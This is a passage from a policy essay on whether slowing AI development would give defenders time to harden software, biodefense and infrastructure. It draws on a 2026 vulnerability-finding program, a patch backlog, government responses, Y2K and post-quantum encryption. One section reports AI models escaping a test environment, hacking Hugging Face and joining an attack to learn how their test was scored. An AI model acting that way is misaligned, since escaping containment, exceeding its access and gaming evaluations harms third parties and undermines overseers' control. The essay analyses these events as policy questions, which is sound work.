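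Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. The order was meant to keep Mythos 5 from attackers, but defenders also lost access to it for two weeks. The department let some trusted defenders back in on 26 June and ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

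Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models this capable within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was quicker, as CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* describes its GPT-5.5-Cyber finding and attacking similar flaws that spring. According to CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either already has such models or will in slightly less than a year. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that freely downloadable models usually lag by about eight months, a period that would end in early December if counted from April.

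Some experts doubt that there was much of a head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its gain in finding them was unclear. If that is right, the partners' main advantage was learning which flaws an attacker could actually use.

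### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Several companies were quick to repair their own products. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

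The results for open-source software were much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. When the model flags a possible flaw, an outside security firm normally tries to reproduce it, and the project's maintainers get a report if it is real. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved some of the first figures:

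| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week. If the reports had stopped in November, patching the remaining 4,458 flaws at that pace would have taken almost four years. Some of these may be false alarms that need no patch, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check.

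In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most of its reports were still within the usual 90 days for writing a patch. By November, that period had ended for the first batch. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of that batch in more than five months. The true maximum is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). In Project Zero's record, where large companies were responsible for fixing most of the flaws, the share fixed was above 90 percent.

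In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the prominent critic Patrick Garrity arrived at a much lower number, counting only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, 15 more than in September. But the dashboard had gained about 200 patches since September, when Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported its total as 421, so patching was slow but had not stalled. The ledger omits a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, which may explain the difference.

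Garrity also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity thinks this suggests the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers found them, because a flaw often becomes public only when a patch is ready.

Too few people were available to check reports and write patches, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By October the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them.

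This is faster for Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service does little for an exhausted volunteer like the one who maintained xz.

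Companies fixing their own code had fewer of these problems. In three weeks that spring, customers of another Anthropic product used an older, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, about four times as many as open-source maintainers patched between May and November. A company can assign an engineer to a flaw in its own code the day it finds it, and having someone responsible for acting on the results mattered more than having the most powerful model.

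### The PHP flaws

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, put patching under more pressure in October. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October after researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. By then, researchers could clearly find dangerous flaws in essential software without Mythos.

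Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the patches. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks.

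It is encouraging that the maintainers produced patches and that large sites were willing to inconvenience their users while they dealt with the problem. But five days without mass attacks is little evidence of how many small sites installed the patches, and some owners may not know that their sites use PHP. The same month, Infosecurity Magazine reported Moody's estimate that flaws attackers exploit typically take three months to patch.

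The fear probably helped, as it sped up vaccination when Delta reached New Zealand. The other flaws waiting for patches seem unlikely to prompt the same urgency, since most have no name and never appear in the news.

### From access to defense

*Beyond Glasswing*, published by Ee and Kraprayoon in June, argues that giving defenders a model early does little good unless somebody also chooses whom to help first, turns the model into tools they can use, and gets those tools to them. It focuses mainly on hospitals, utilities and ports, which have weak defenses but have often escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had other targets. Cheap AI attackers would remove that protection. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and varied market, so Ee and Kraprayoon want a government program modeled on Operation Warp Speed.

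They suggest choosing whom to help by reach, such as a cloud provider whose defenses protect all its customers, or by consequences, such as a power company where damage would spread quickly. Anthropic's June expansion used both criteria. It brought in organizations from power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Many were suppliers whose software other organizations depend on. That is a sensible place to start, but a supplier's patch protects a small water utility only after the utility installs it.

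The second task is hard because a hospital cannot let an AI system change settings on machines that patients depend on, and its staff need time to learn when to trust the system. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend testing tools on digital copies of real control systems. They cite a federal program spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals but mention nothing similar for water or power. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that in October Anthropic recruited 11 firms to bring Claude to defenders of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. That is progress on the right problem, although CSIS finds that the best results from AI defenses so far come from pilots and controlled settings.

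Efforts to get tools to the weakest defenders have made the least visible progress. The essay proposes sending engineers to work inside utilities and hospitals, perhaps through a national service program like AmeriCorps. CISA would be the obvious agency to organize this because it already has relationships with many of these institutions, but it was in no condition to take on more work.

### Policy moved and budgets did not

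The White House reacted to Mythos within weeks. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before other trusted partners received it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The order President Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days and made the arrangement voluntary, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Aaj TV's *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026) reports that the order also asked the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws.

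The order against Anthropic came ten days later. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its newest models to a small group of partners before releasing them more widely. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) criticizes these reversals as improvised. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, had suggested approving AI models the way regulators approve drugs. Officials were evidently alarmed, but they argued mostly about who could use the models and when.

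CISA, meanwhile, was trying to do more with fewer people. PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026) reports that in June the agency was turning to "ruthless" prioritization as it took on new AI duties. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut CISA's funding by another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs. The proposed cut is about a quarter of the agency's 2026 budget. The administration was still requesting it in October, six months after Mythos.

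That month CISA's head of vulnerability response decided to leave (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). The agency also began a yearlong review of its services while it rebuilt its staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The review may be useful, but a year is longer than most estimates of how long the head start would last.

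Congress might reverse the cuts. In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to study how the cuts had affected CISA (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Starks (2026) predicted aggressive oversight of CISA's budget in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*. If the money returns in 2027, the election will probably have been a bigger reason than Mythos.

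CSIS asked Congress to pay for work on open-source software and to help small businesses and local utilities. So far the clearest new funding for shared software has come from AI companies, and most of it supports finding flaws. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value and bring maintainers more reports of flaws, which the donations can pay people to read.

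### Biology

Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider Mythos an easy case. A few weeks may be enough for a software company to patch its most dangerous flaws, while stockpiles, disease surveillance and vaccines take years. If governments wait for a model that can help design a weapon, most of the defenses will come too late.

An early warning came in 2026, when Mythos-class models did better than specialized systems at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill useful in gene therapy and possibly in making dangerous viruses. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry questions to its weaker model. This delays misuse but does not build the defenses needed if another company releases a similar model without safeguards.

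Some private investors have put money into biodefense because of AI. In late 2025 OpenAI backed the startups Valthos, which raised $30 million, and Red Queen Bio, which raised $15 million. The OpenAI Foundation's much larger pledge covers several causes, so its total doesn't show how much biodefense will get. None of the main directives in the federal government's June order concerned biological defense, judging by the summary in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The large US health-security sums in 2026 were for Ebola.

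Experts on pandemic preparedness have had far larger amounts in mind. Raj Panjabi led the White House's biodefense work in 2022, when it published a strategy that depended on the administration's five-year, $88.2 billion request to Congress. The two startups together raised about 0.3 percent of one year of that request. In *Science* in 2021, the economist Alex Tabarrok and several colleagues valued the capacity to make 3 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year at $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per course. Companies sold vaccines for a tiny fraction of that, so they stood to gain much less from building factories than the world did.

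That estimate is for a pandemic already under way, and the value of standby factories depends on how likely the next one is. Still, even a slight increase in risk from AI would justify spending more than $45 million.

### Alarm without mass harm

The alarm over Mythos drew private money and effort to defense. The partners put engineers to work within weeks, and the breached organizations that IBM resurveyed in May had raised their spending plans. The alarm also changed federal policy faster than most disasters do. But public funding for defense barely changed, and the main agency for civilian cybersecurity spent the year trying to recover from cuts.

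Eight months is a short time to judge a yearly budget, and Congress could still act. But it passed Ebola funding in 2014 less than three months after the Dallas case, so the budget calendar alone doesn't explain the difference. In 2026 legislators had no victims to respond to, only warnings from companies that were selling the AI they warned about.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's claim that resilience is the most neglected defense against AI risk fits the public side of the defensive response better than the private side. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. The open-source backlog is a good example, since the models found flaws much faster than people could deal with them.

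The delayed releases of 2026 are an uncertain guide to how defenders would use a slowdown, because they had the dangerous model itself then and could list what to fix. If a slowdown left them with only forecasts, they would probably find it even harder to get anyone to pay for fixes.

Project Glasswing did not slow AI progress. Anthropic had a successor to Mythos Preview ready in two months, and the number of candidate flaws grew by nearly two-thirds between May and November. If models stopped improving, the flaws that are easier to find might eventually run out, and maintainers could start to catch up.

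At the 2026 pace, defenders would patch about 1,200 flaws a year, roughly a quarter of those waiting for a fix in November, and existing models would keep finding more. Paying enough people to double that pace would get as many flaws patched in one year as a two-year slowdown would at the 2026 pace, and it would not require AI companies or governments to agree.

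## Whether a slowdown would come with alarm, or dull it

The third premise of the skeptical argument is that slowing AI would not create the alarm that gets defenses funded. The obvious reply is that a slowdown would happen only if people were already alarmed, because it would cost powerful companies a lot of money and every government would worry that its rivals might keep going. Frightened officials might also pay for vaccine plants and security for utilities.

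Whether a slowdown would come with alarm about outbreaks depends on why voters demanded it. They might want slower AI because they are losing their jobs, or because they dislike chatbots talking to their children. A slowdown adopted on those grounds would give health agencies more time but no new reason to prepare for an outbreak.

### July to November 2026

In July 2026 some OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. The evaluator METR found in August that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

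The break-in quickly led to calls for slower AI development. Sam Altman, who had criticized the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, now thought companies might have to pace development to leave "enough time for society to harden" (quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*). OpenAI paused training on the models involved, and more than a thousand AI company employees signed the July letter on pacing.

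Defense got some attention too. On 27 July dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build free AI tools for defenders. Three days earlier many of them had urged the US government not to ban AI models that anyone can download, so the alliance also served their business interests. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses. That is more than three times what six large companies pledged for open-source security in 2022, but it was only a request.

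The next scare came on 9 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views within a week, according to Noah Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences. President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown. Amodei published his first essay on pacing three days after Coxon's post, and other leading figures in AI quickly backed him. Altman told a conference that the world was right to be afraid of AI's power and that a company's safety measures should not depend on what its rivals do, according to Constantin's *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (2026).

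Noah Smith isn't sure why this resignation had such an effect when earlier ones had not. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google over similar fears in 2023. A 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers had already found that the median respondent gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. People may have been readier to listen after the break-in, or after AI solved a famous mathematical problem. It is hard to predict which warning will alarm the public, so it would be hard to time a slowdown to coincide with that alarm.

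By the end of November, the calls for pacing had become fairly specific. Amodei wanted a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Delaying one training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but a public health agency can't do much with an extra month.

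Public funding for defense barely changed. In October the administration was still asking Congress to cut CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. The lawsuit may make AI companies more careful, but it doesn't fund security staff at places like hospitals.

Five months of fear produced many proposals for slowing AI, some short voluntary delays and some private work on defense. Budgets take longer to write, and the new Congress has not yet met. Sean O'Kane, a host of TechCrunch's *Equity* podcast, pointed out in the summer that AI companies' caution often reverses once their incentives push them to go faster. A voluntary slowdown may therefore fade, as preparedness budgets do, before public money for defense arrives.

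### What COVID-19 did to risky research

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, argued in 2022 that warning shots would probably change little. The year before, he had been telling people worried about AI to treat biosecurity policy as practice. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments were still funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous and had put no serious money into better protection. Stopping those experiments should have been much easier than restraining AI, because only a few researchers wanted them, while AI has enormous commercial backing.

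Several commenters disagreed. One listed dangers that governments had acted on, sometimes before any harm occurred, including asteroids, the Y2K computer bug and poorly guarded Soviet nuclear weapons. Someone defending Soares answered that AI is a much harder problem than any of those, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. Others thought one failure proved little, or that campaigners had hardly tried. One commenter said activists normally expect a major law to take six to ten years, and gave the example of Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices, which followed an eight-year campaign that cost $100 million. A commenter in Britain had found pandemic policy surprisingly easy to influence.

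COVID-19 was also an ambiguous warning about laboratory research, because nobody knew whether research had caused it. The Hugging Face break-in was a clearer warning, because everyone agreed on which models had done it.

Later American policy weakens Soares's example, because the pandemic did eventually lead to restrictions, though they took years and fell far short of a worldwide ban. In December 2022 Congress barred the federal health department from funding work on potential pandemic germs at laboratories in China and several other countries. In May 2025 President Trump called for new rules on risky virus research and ordered agencies to suspend funding for the most dangerous experiments until those rules were ready. The National Institutes of Health then halted dozens of studies.

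But this gives little reason to expect that fear will lead governments to fund defense. The administration that suspended the experiments was also trying to cut grants to health departments. Restricting dangerous research appealed to people who distrusted public health agencies, while funding disease surveillance meant giving those agencies money. A frightened government could likewise slow AI by restricting the companies, without improving the defenses of hospitals and water plants.

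Soares, or at least his readers, were too pessimistic about AI researchers. One reader ran a prediction market that gave only a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Judging by the July 2026 letter, the break-in did roughly that. Another reader suggested that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down even if governments did nothing, and perhaps gain a couple of years. In 2026 the companies reacted faster than governments, but they have probably gained only weeks so far.

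### Fear can pay for the wrong thing

Even a government that spends money after a scare may choose badly. Research funders moved from SARS to Ebola to Zika as each virus made the news. The biggest defensive project to follow the Hugging Face break-in was for cybersecurity, and the break-in gave no one a reason to put air filters in schools.

People also drew different lessons from it. The hosts of *Equity* thought OpenAI had mostly failed to secure its own test environment, and O'Kane compared the noisy attack to the Watergate burglary. People who agree with them will want better-guarded testing, while those who see a machine with hostile goals will want a ban. If the next scare involves terrorists or a foreign government using AI, officials may decide to respond by building better AI faster.

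In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a supporter of a pause interviews a critic called antra, who agrees that AI is moving too fast but expects lobbyists and politicians to take over any plan that depends on a moment of fear. The critic's optimistic guess is a 50 percent chance of good regulation after an incident, and antra thinks bad regulation would permanently damage alignment work. The critic predicts that a pause would go about as well as "flattening the curve", the effort to slow the spread of COVID-19.

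That comparison is weaker evidence against a slowdown than it first appears. Hong Kong and China wasted much of the time they gained by holding back the virus, but New Zealand and Australia used theirs to vaccinate nearly everyone. Antra's worry about hastily written regulation is more convincing, because a badly designed slowdown could set back research without helping defenders.

### Could a slowdown reassure people?

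A slowdown might also calm the fear that produced it. Once leaders have announced that AI is under control, legislators may believe them and spend the money on something else. This is conjecture, because no study seems to have measured whether slowing a dangerous technology reduces support for defending against it.

The closest case is probably Hong Kong, where two years of keeping COVID-19 out may have made vaccinating old people seem less urgent. In related psychology research in the 1990s, Elke Weber found that farmers in the American Midwest who worried about climate change might change how they grew their crops, how they priced them or which government policies they supported, but rarely did more than one of these. Weber's explanation, called single-action bias, is that the first step relieves the worry. The farmers might also have had no time or money for a second one.

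A slowdown could instead keep AI in the news for years. It would cost AI companies a lot of money, and they would keep lobbying to end it. In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, Nora Belrose predicted that the question of when to lift a pause would become a "highly politicized culture war issue". But the news would be about the slowdown itself, and a senator could have strong views on that without considering how to protect water utilities.

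### A year of wartime effort

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made the best-known case that a short delay would be enough. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that favor defense, such as air filtering and secure software. Critics had told him that superintelligence might be only a few years away, leaving too little time to build them. He answered that regulation could first make people legally liable for harm their AI systems cause. If that proved insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years "at a critical period".

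To enforce the cut, every industrial-scale AI chip would contain a secure component that let it run only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would cover all the chips, so nobody could quietly exempt a favored company or army. Until a crisis came, the system would place little burden on developers. Buterin calls it a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. The pause would give people time to build defenses against cyberattacks, engineered plagues and mass manipulation.

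Buterin thinks one or two years would be so valuable because people work differently in an emergency. A year of "wartime mode", he writes, can easily be worth a hundred years of work under complacency. (His post warns against overstating the value of one or two years, but he evidently meant understating it.)

A hundredfold gain isn't absurd for some tasks. After the 2015 breach of federal personnel files, the share of civilian agency users with strong logins rose by 30 percentage points in a month. Reaching the first 42 percent had taken about eleven years, so agencies were briefly working about ninety times faster, though they had spent some of those years buying the equipment and issuing the cards. COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months and the previous record, for mumps, was about four years, so even Operation Warp Speed was only about four times as fast. Construction and clinical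 trials don't speed up nearly as much as switching on a stricter login.

Timing would still matter with a factor of four. In the earlier decay example, a one-year delay that starts at the crisis brings more than three times as much spending as one that starts six years later. Buterin leaves open whether wartime effort would continue once the machines had stopped. In a war the enemy keeps attacking, but if governments switched off nearly all the industrial AI chips, the immediate danger would mostly disappear, and legislators might relax their efforts during the following year.

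### Slowing early or saving the delay

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, calls a delay saved for the last moment a "surgical pause". If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would pause for just under two years. Alignment researchers would then have the most advanced models to study. Waiting would also help with hardening, because defenders would know more about what they were facing and more people would probably be frightened enough to help.

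*Pause For Thought* acknowledges that the right moment to pause may come without anyone recognizing it. Supporters of a surgical pause suggest being very cautious in estimating both when the danger will arrive and how large the lead is. Anyone who waits for clear proof of danger could easily wait too long.

Early and late slowdowns of the same length give slow projects the same total time. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away and governments can delay it by one year. It arrives in four years whether they slow down now or near the end of the three years. A vaccine plant that takes four years to build will be ready in either case, provided somebody starts building now. The advantage of an early slowdown is that the builders know they have the extra year. A late one helps them only if they trust a promise that governments might not keep.

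An early pause also has a drawback for defenders. Computer chips would keep improving during the pause, so when it ended, companies could train much more powerful models than before. Progress might then come in one jump instead of gradually. Defenders would have gained time before the dangerous models arrived, but they would see fewer intermediate models and so have less warning of what the dangerous ones could do.

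Lifland wants an early pause partly to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Noah Smith likewise thinks China needs to be properly scared, which American warning shots may not achieve.

It may be possible to combine the two approaches by preparing the means to slow AI development early and saving most of the delay for later. Buterin's chips would have to be in data centers long before a crisis. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., August 2026) argues that the US government could impose a slowdown almost immediately, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Once regulators could run it, the system the paper recommends would let companies advance whenever they had strong evidence that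 it was safe. That would give people more time to use capable AI systems for safety research and for improving institutions. Those systems could also help defenders, although attackers might steal or copy them in the meantime.

### Slower tools for defenders

Any slowdown in AI could also delay the tools that defenders use. How much that matters depends on whether defenders are held back by a lack of better AI.

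A commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that with even a small head start, defenders can patch every flaw that Mythos can find. The backlog from Anthropic's open-source scanning contradicts this, since by November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the reported flaws. Delaying the next model would do those maintainers little harm. It would do more harm if that model could safely test and install patches by itself, or replace a hospital's old software, because each year of delay would leave the hospital exposed to attackers using existing models.

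For biology, however, the essay itself argues that AI increases the danger from engineered germs well before it can remove that danger. Nobody today knows how to make a germ that would kill everyone, but general progress in biology could eventually make it possible, even if every AI system refused to help directly. If AI packed a century of progress into a decade, governments would have a tenth as long to notice each new danger and respond.

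Another commenter objects that this treats AI as having a single speed, when developers and governments could direct it toward monitoring for outbreaks and other defensive work, which might gain a lot of time. That is a fair criticism, but many of the best defenses against a pandemic, such as air filters in classrooms, depend less on intelligence than on construction and manufacturing. A slowdown would probably help these defenses more than it hurt them.

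The design of the slowdown also matters. Buterin's cut would leave the world with 1 to 10 percent of its computing power, which defenders would have to share with everyone else. Lifland and colleagues suggest an approach that would be much better for hardening, in which AI companies devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, to running models for outside customers. That would leave less for building new models, while a utility or security firm could keep using the existing ones.

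### What the time would be for

In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, responds to a June 2026 Anthropic report that discussed a worldwide pause. The report acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but Hahn says it left those questions unanswered. Hahn asks, "a pause toward what, exactly?" and writes that a pause without conditions for ending it is only a deferral.

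Some people who want AI stopped reply that you put out a house fire before planning how to prevent the next one. That is reasonable if the danger is immediate, but it doesn't help a health agency decide what to build. In the earlier cases where a delay bought time, people worked faster when they knew what would end it. David Manheim's proposal in the 2023 debate comes closer to providing a clear endpoint, because the pause would last until governments had set up an agency to monitor advanced models. A similar condition could require hardening, such as screening every DNA order or replacing the most vulnerable water systems. But tying a slowdown to the slowest utility in the country could make it last almost indefinitely, and companies would have a good argument for ignoring the condition.

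Hahn also doubts that time alone would improve the judgment of the people who have to use it. Policymakers and regulators already rely on AI to do research and weigh evidence, and a pause on new models would not stop that. Hahn worries that this reliance could erode their own judgment.

The AI Futures Project thinks alignment will take many years, which would make all of this harder. Lifland does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Antra doubts that governments could prevent secret training for more than three or four years. If Lifland is right and governments somehow provide the time alignment needs, wartime effort might cover the first year or two. After that, defenders would depend on whatever legislatures and companies pay for once people are no longer frightened.

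## What has kept preparation going without a crisis

The last premise of the skeptical argument is that only alarm keeps preparation going. The largest exception is probably the work to fix the Y2K bug in the world's computers before 1 January 2000. The United States spent about $100 billion on it, although no disaster had come first.

### The year 2000 repair

For decades, programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory. A computer using these dates would read 2000 as 1900, and might then miscalculate a pension, reject a credit card or stop working. Fixing a program meant finding every date in it, correcting the code and testing the result.

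Most of the money spent on Y2K preparation was private. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts the federal government's share at $8.5 billion. The committee's earlier report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, shows AT&T's estimate of its costs rising from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. Companies took much of this money from their existing technology budgets. They had good reason to pay, because a company whose billing system failed would lose the money itself, whereas much of the harm from a data breach falls on customers.

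Regulators mattered most where they already had power over an industry. Bank examiners checked each bank's progress against set dates, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acted against brokers that failed to report their progress. Auditors asked their clients about the problem, though their profession said they were not certifying anyone's repairs. Elsewhere, officials relied on companies' own accounts of their readiness, a practice the Senate committee compared to "letting students grade their own tests". An SEC rule required public companies to disclose their progress, but companies that were behind were reluctant to admit it, partly for fear of lawsuits.

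Congress responded with a 1998 law limiting the liability of companies that shared information in good faith and a 1999 law encouraging companies and their customers to fix problems before going to court. Banks, phone companies and power companies also began publishing assessments of each other because each depended on the rest.

Two things helped sustain Y2K preparation. Nobody could move the date, and an organization could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. The US Navy ran such a test during battle group operations in 1999.

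Y2K caused plenty of alarm, but the alarm grew as the date approached, whereas after a disaster it fades. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K, in December 1998. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, thought half of them weren't sure why they were there. Six months later more than 170 countries came, and nearly all had serious national programs.

A known deadline can evidently hold people's attention as well as a recent disaster can, but this one did not get them to start early. Programmers had known about the flaw for decades, yet they did most of the work in the last five years, and by early 1999 many organizations had time to fix only their most important systems. If someone in 1985 could have postponed the year 2000 by two years, most organizations would probably have started two years later.

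Almost nothing serious went wrong on 1 January 2000, so people argued about whether the money had been wasted, as the preparedness paradox would predict. The best evidence of waste comes from countries that did much less. In September 1999 the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported the Senate committee's forecast that slow repairs abroad would severely disrupt supply chains, which did not happen. A writer in The Harvard Crimson pointed out that Italy had spent far less than the United States and done fine. The Australian economist John Quiggin later added that small businesses and schools that had done little also had few problems.

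The outcome abroad surprised the Senate committee too. The committee suggested that countries that started late had copied tools and lessons from those that started early, and that multinational companies had repaired their own foreign operations. Some countries had set their clocks back, which postponed the problem, or had staff ready to work by hand. Less computerized countries also had fewer systems that could fail. These explanations are reasonable, but some of the American money probably still achieved very little. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail, but a year later, after testing, they expected 0.001 percent to fail.

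Slate found that the Senate committee was the last official body to investigate the repair, and the committee avoided looking closely at whether the money was well spent. The evidence doesn't settle this, but I think it's most likely that banks, phone companies and governments had to fix their main systems, and that much of the work on other equipment was unnecessary.

The organizations set up for the repair closed almost at once. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and a UN-backed international center was due to close the next day. The committee thought a similar center would be useful for later problems, and it expected the next big one to be hacking. The lasting gain was in the computers. The US Postal Service and others replaced old systems completely, and many organizations learned for the first time what equipment they owned.

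### Encryption that a quantum computer cannot break

The move to quantum-resistant encryption is a similar repair, but with no known deadline. Most secure connections begin with an exchange of keys that is safe only because ordinary computers cannot solve certain problems, such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve such problems quickly. No such machine exists yet, but spies can record encrypted messages now and read them if one is built.

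NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. One, ML-KEM, is for exchanging keys, and the other two are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program.

A 2022 presidential memorandum set a 2035 target for the government's move to post-quantum cryptography. In June 2026 President Trump brought the target forward by four to five years, according to The Hacker News (2026). His order (Federal Register, 2026) calls for agencies to change key exchange in their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. It also directs officials to propose a rule holding contractors to the 2030 date. The order provided no funding, although the White House had estimated in 2024 that the move would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

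Adoption of post-quantum encryption has been fast where users didn't have to do anything. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) reports that the share of its visitors whose software supported post-quantum key exchange rose from under 3 percent at the start of 2024 to over 60 percent in February 2026. Browser makers had turned it on in ordinary updates. Cloudflare relays traffic between visitors and many websites, often through a second connection to the website owner's server. Only about 10 percent of those servers supported the new method.

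That was still up from less than 1 percent at the start of 2025, and new default settings in OpenSSL and similar software probably helped. The money that companies gave OpenSSL after Heartbleed may have made this change easier.

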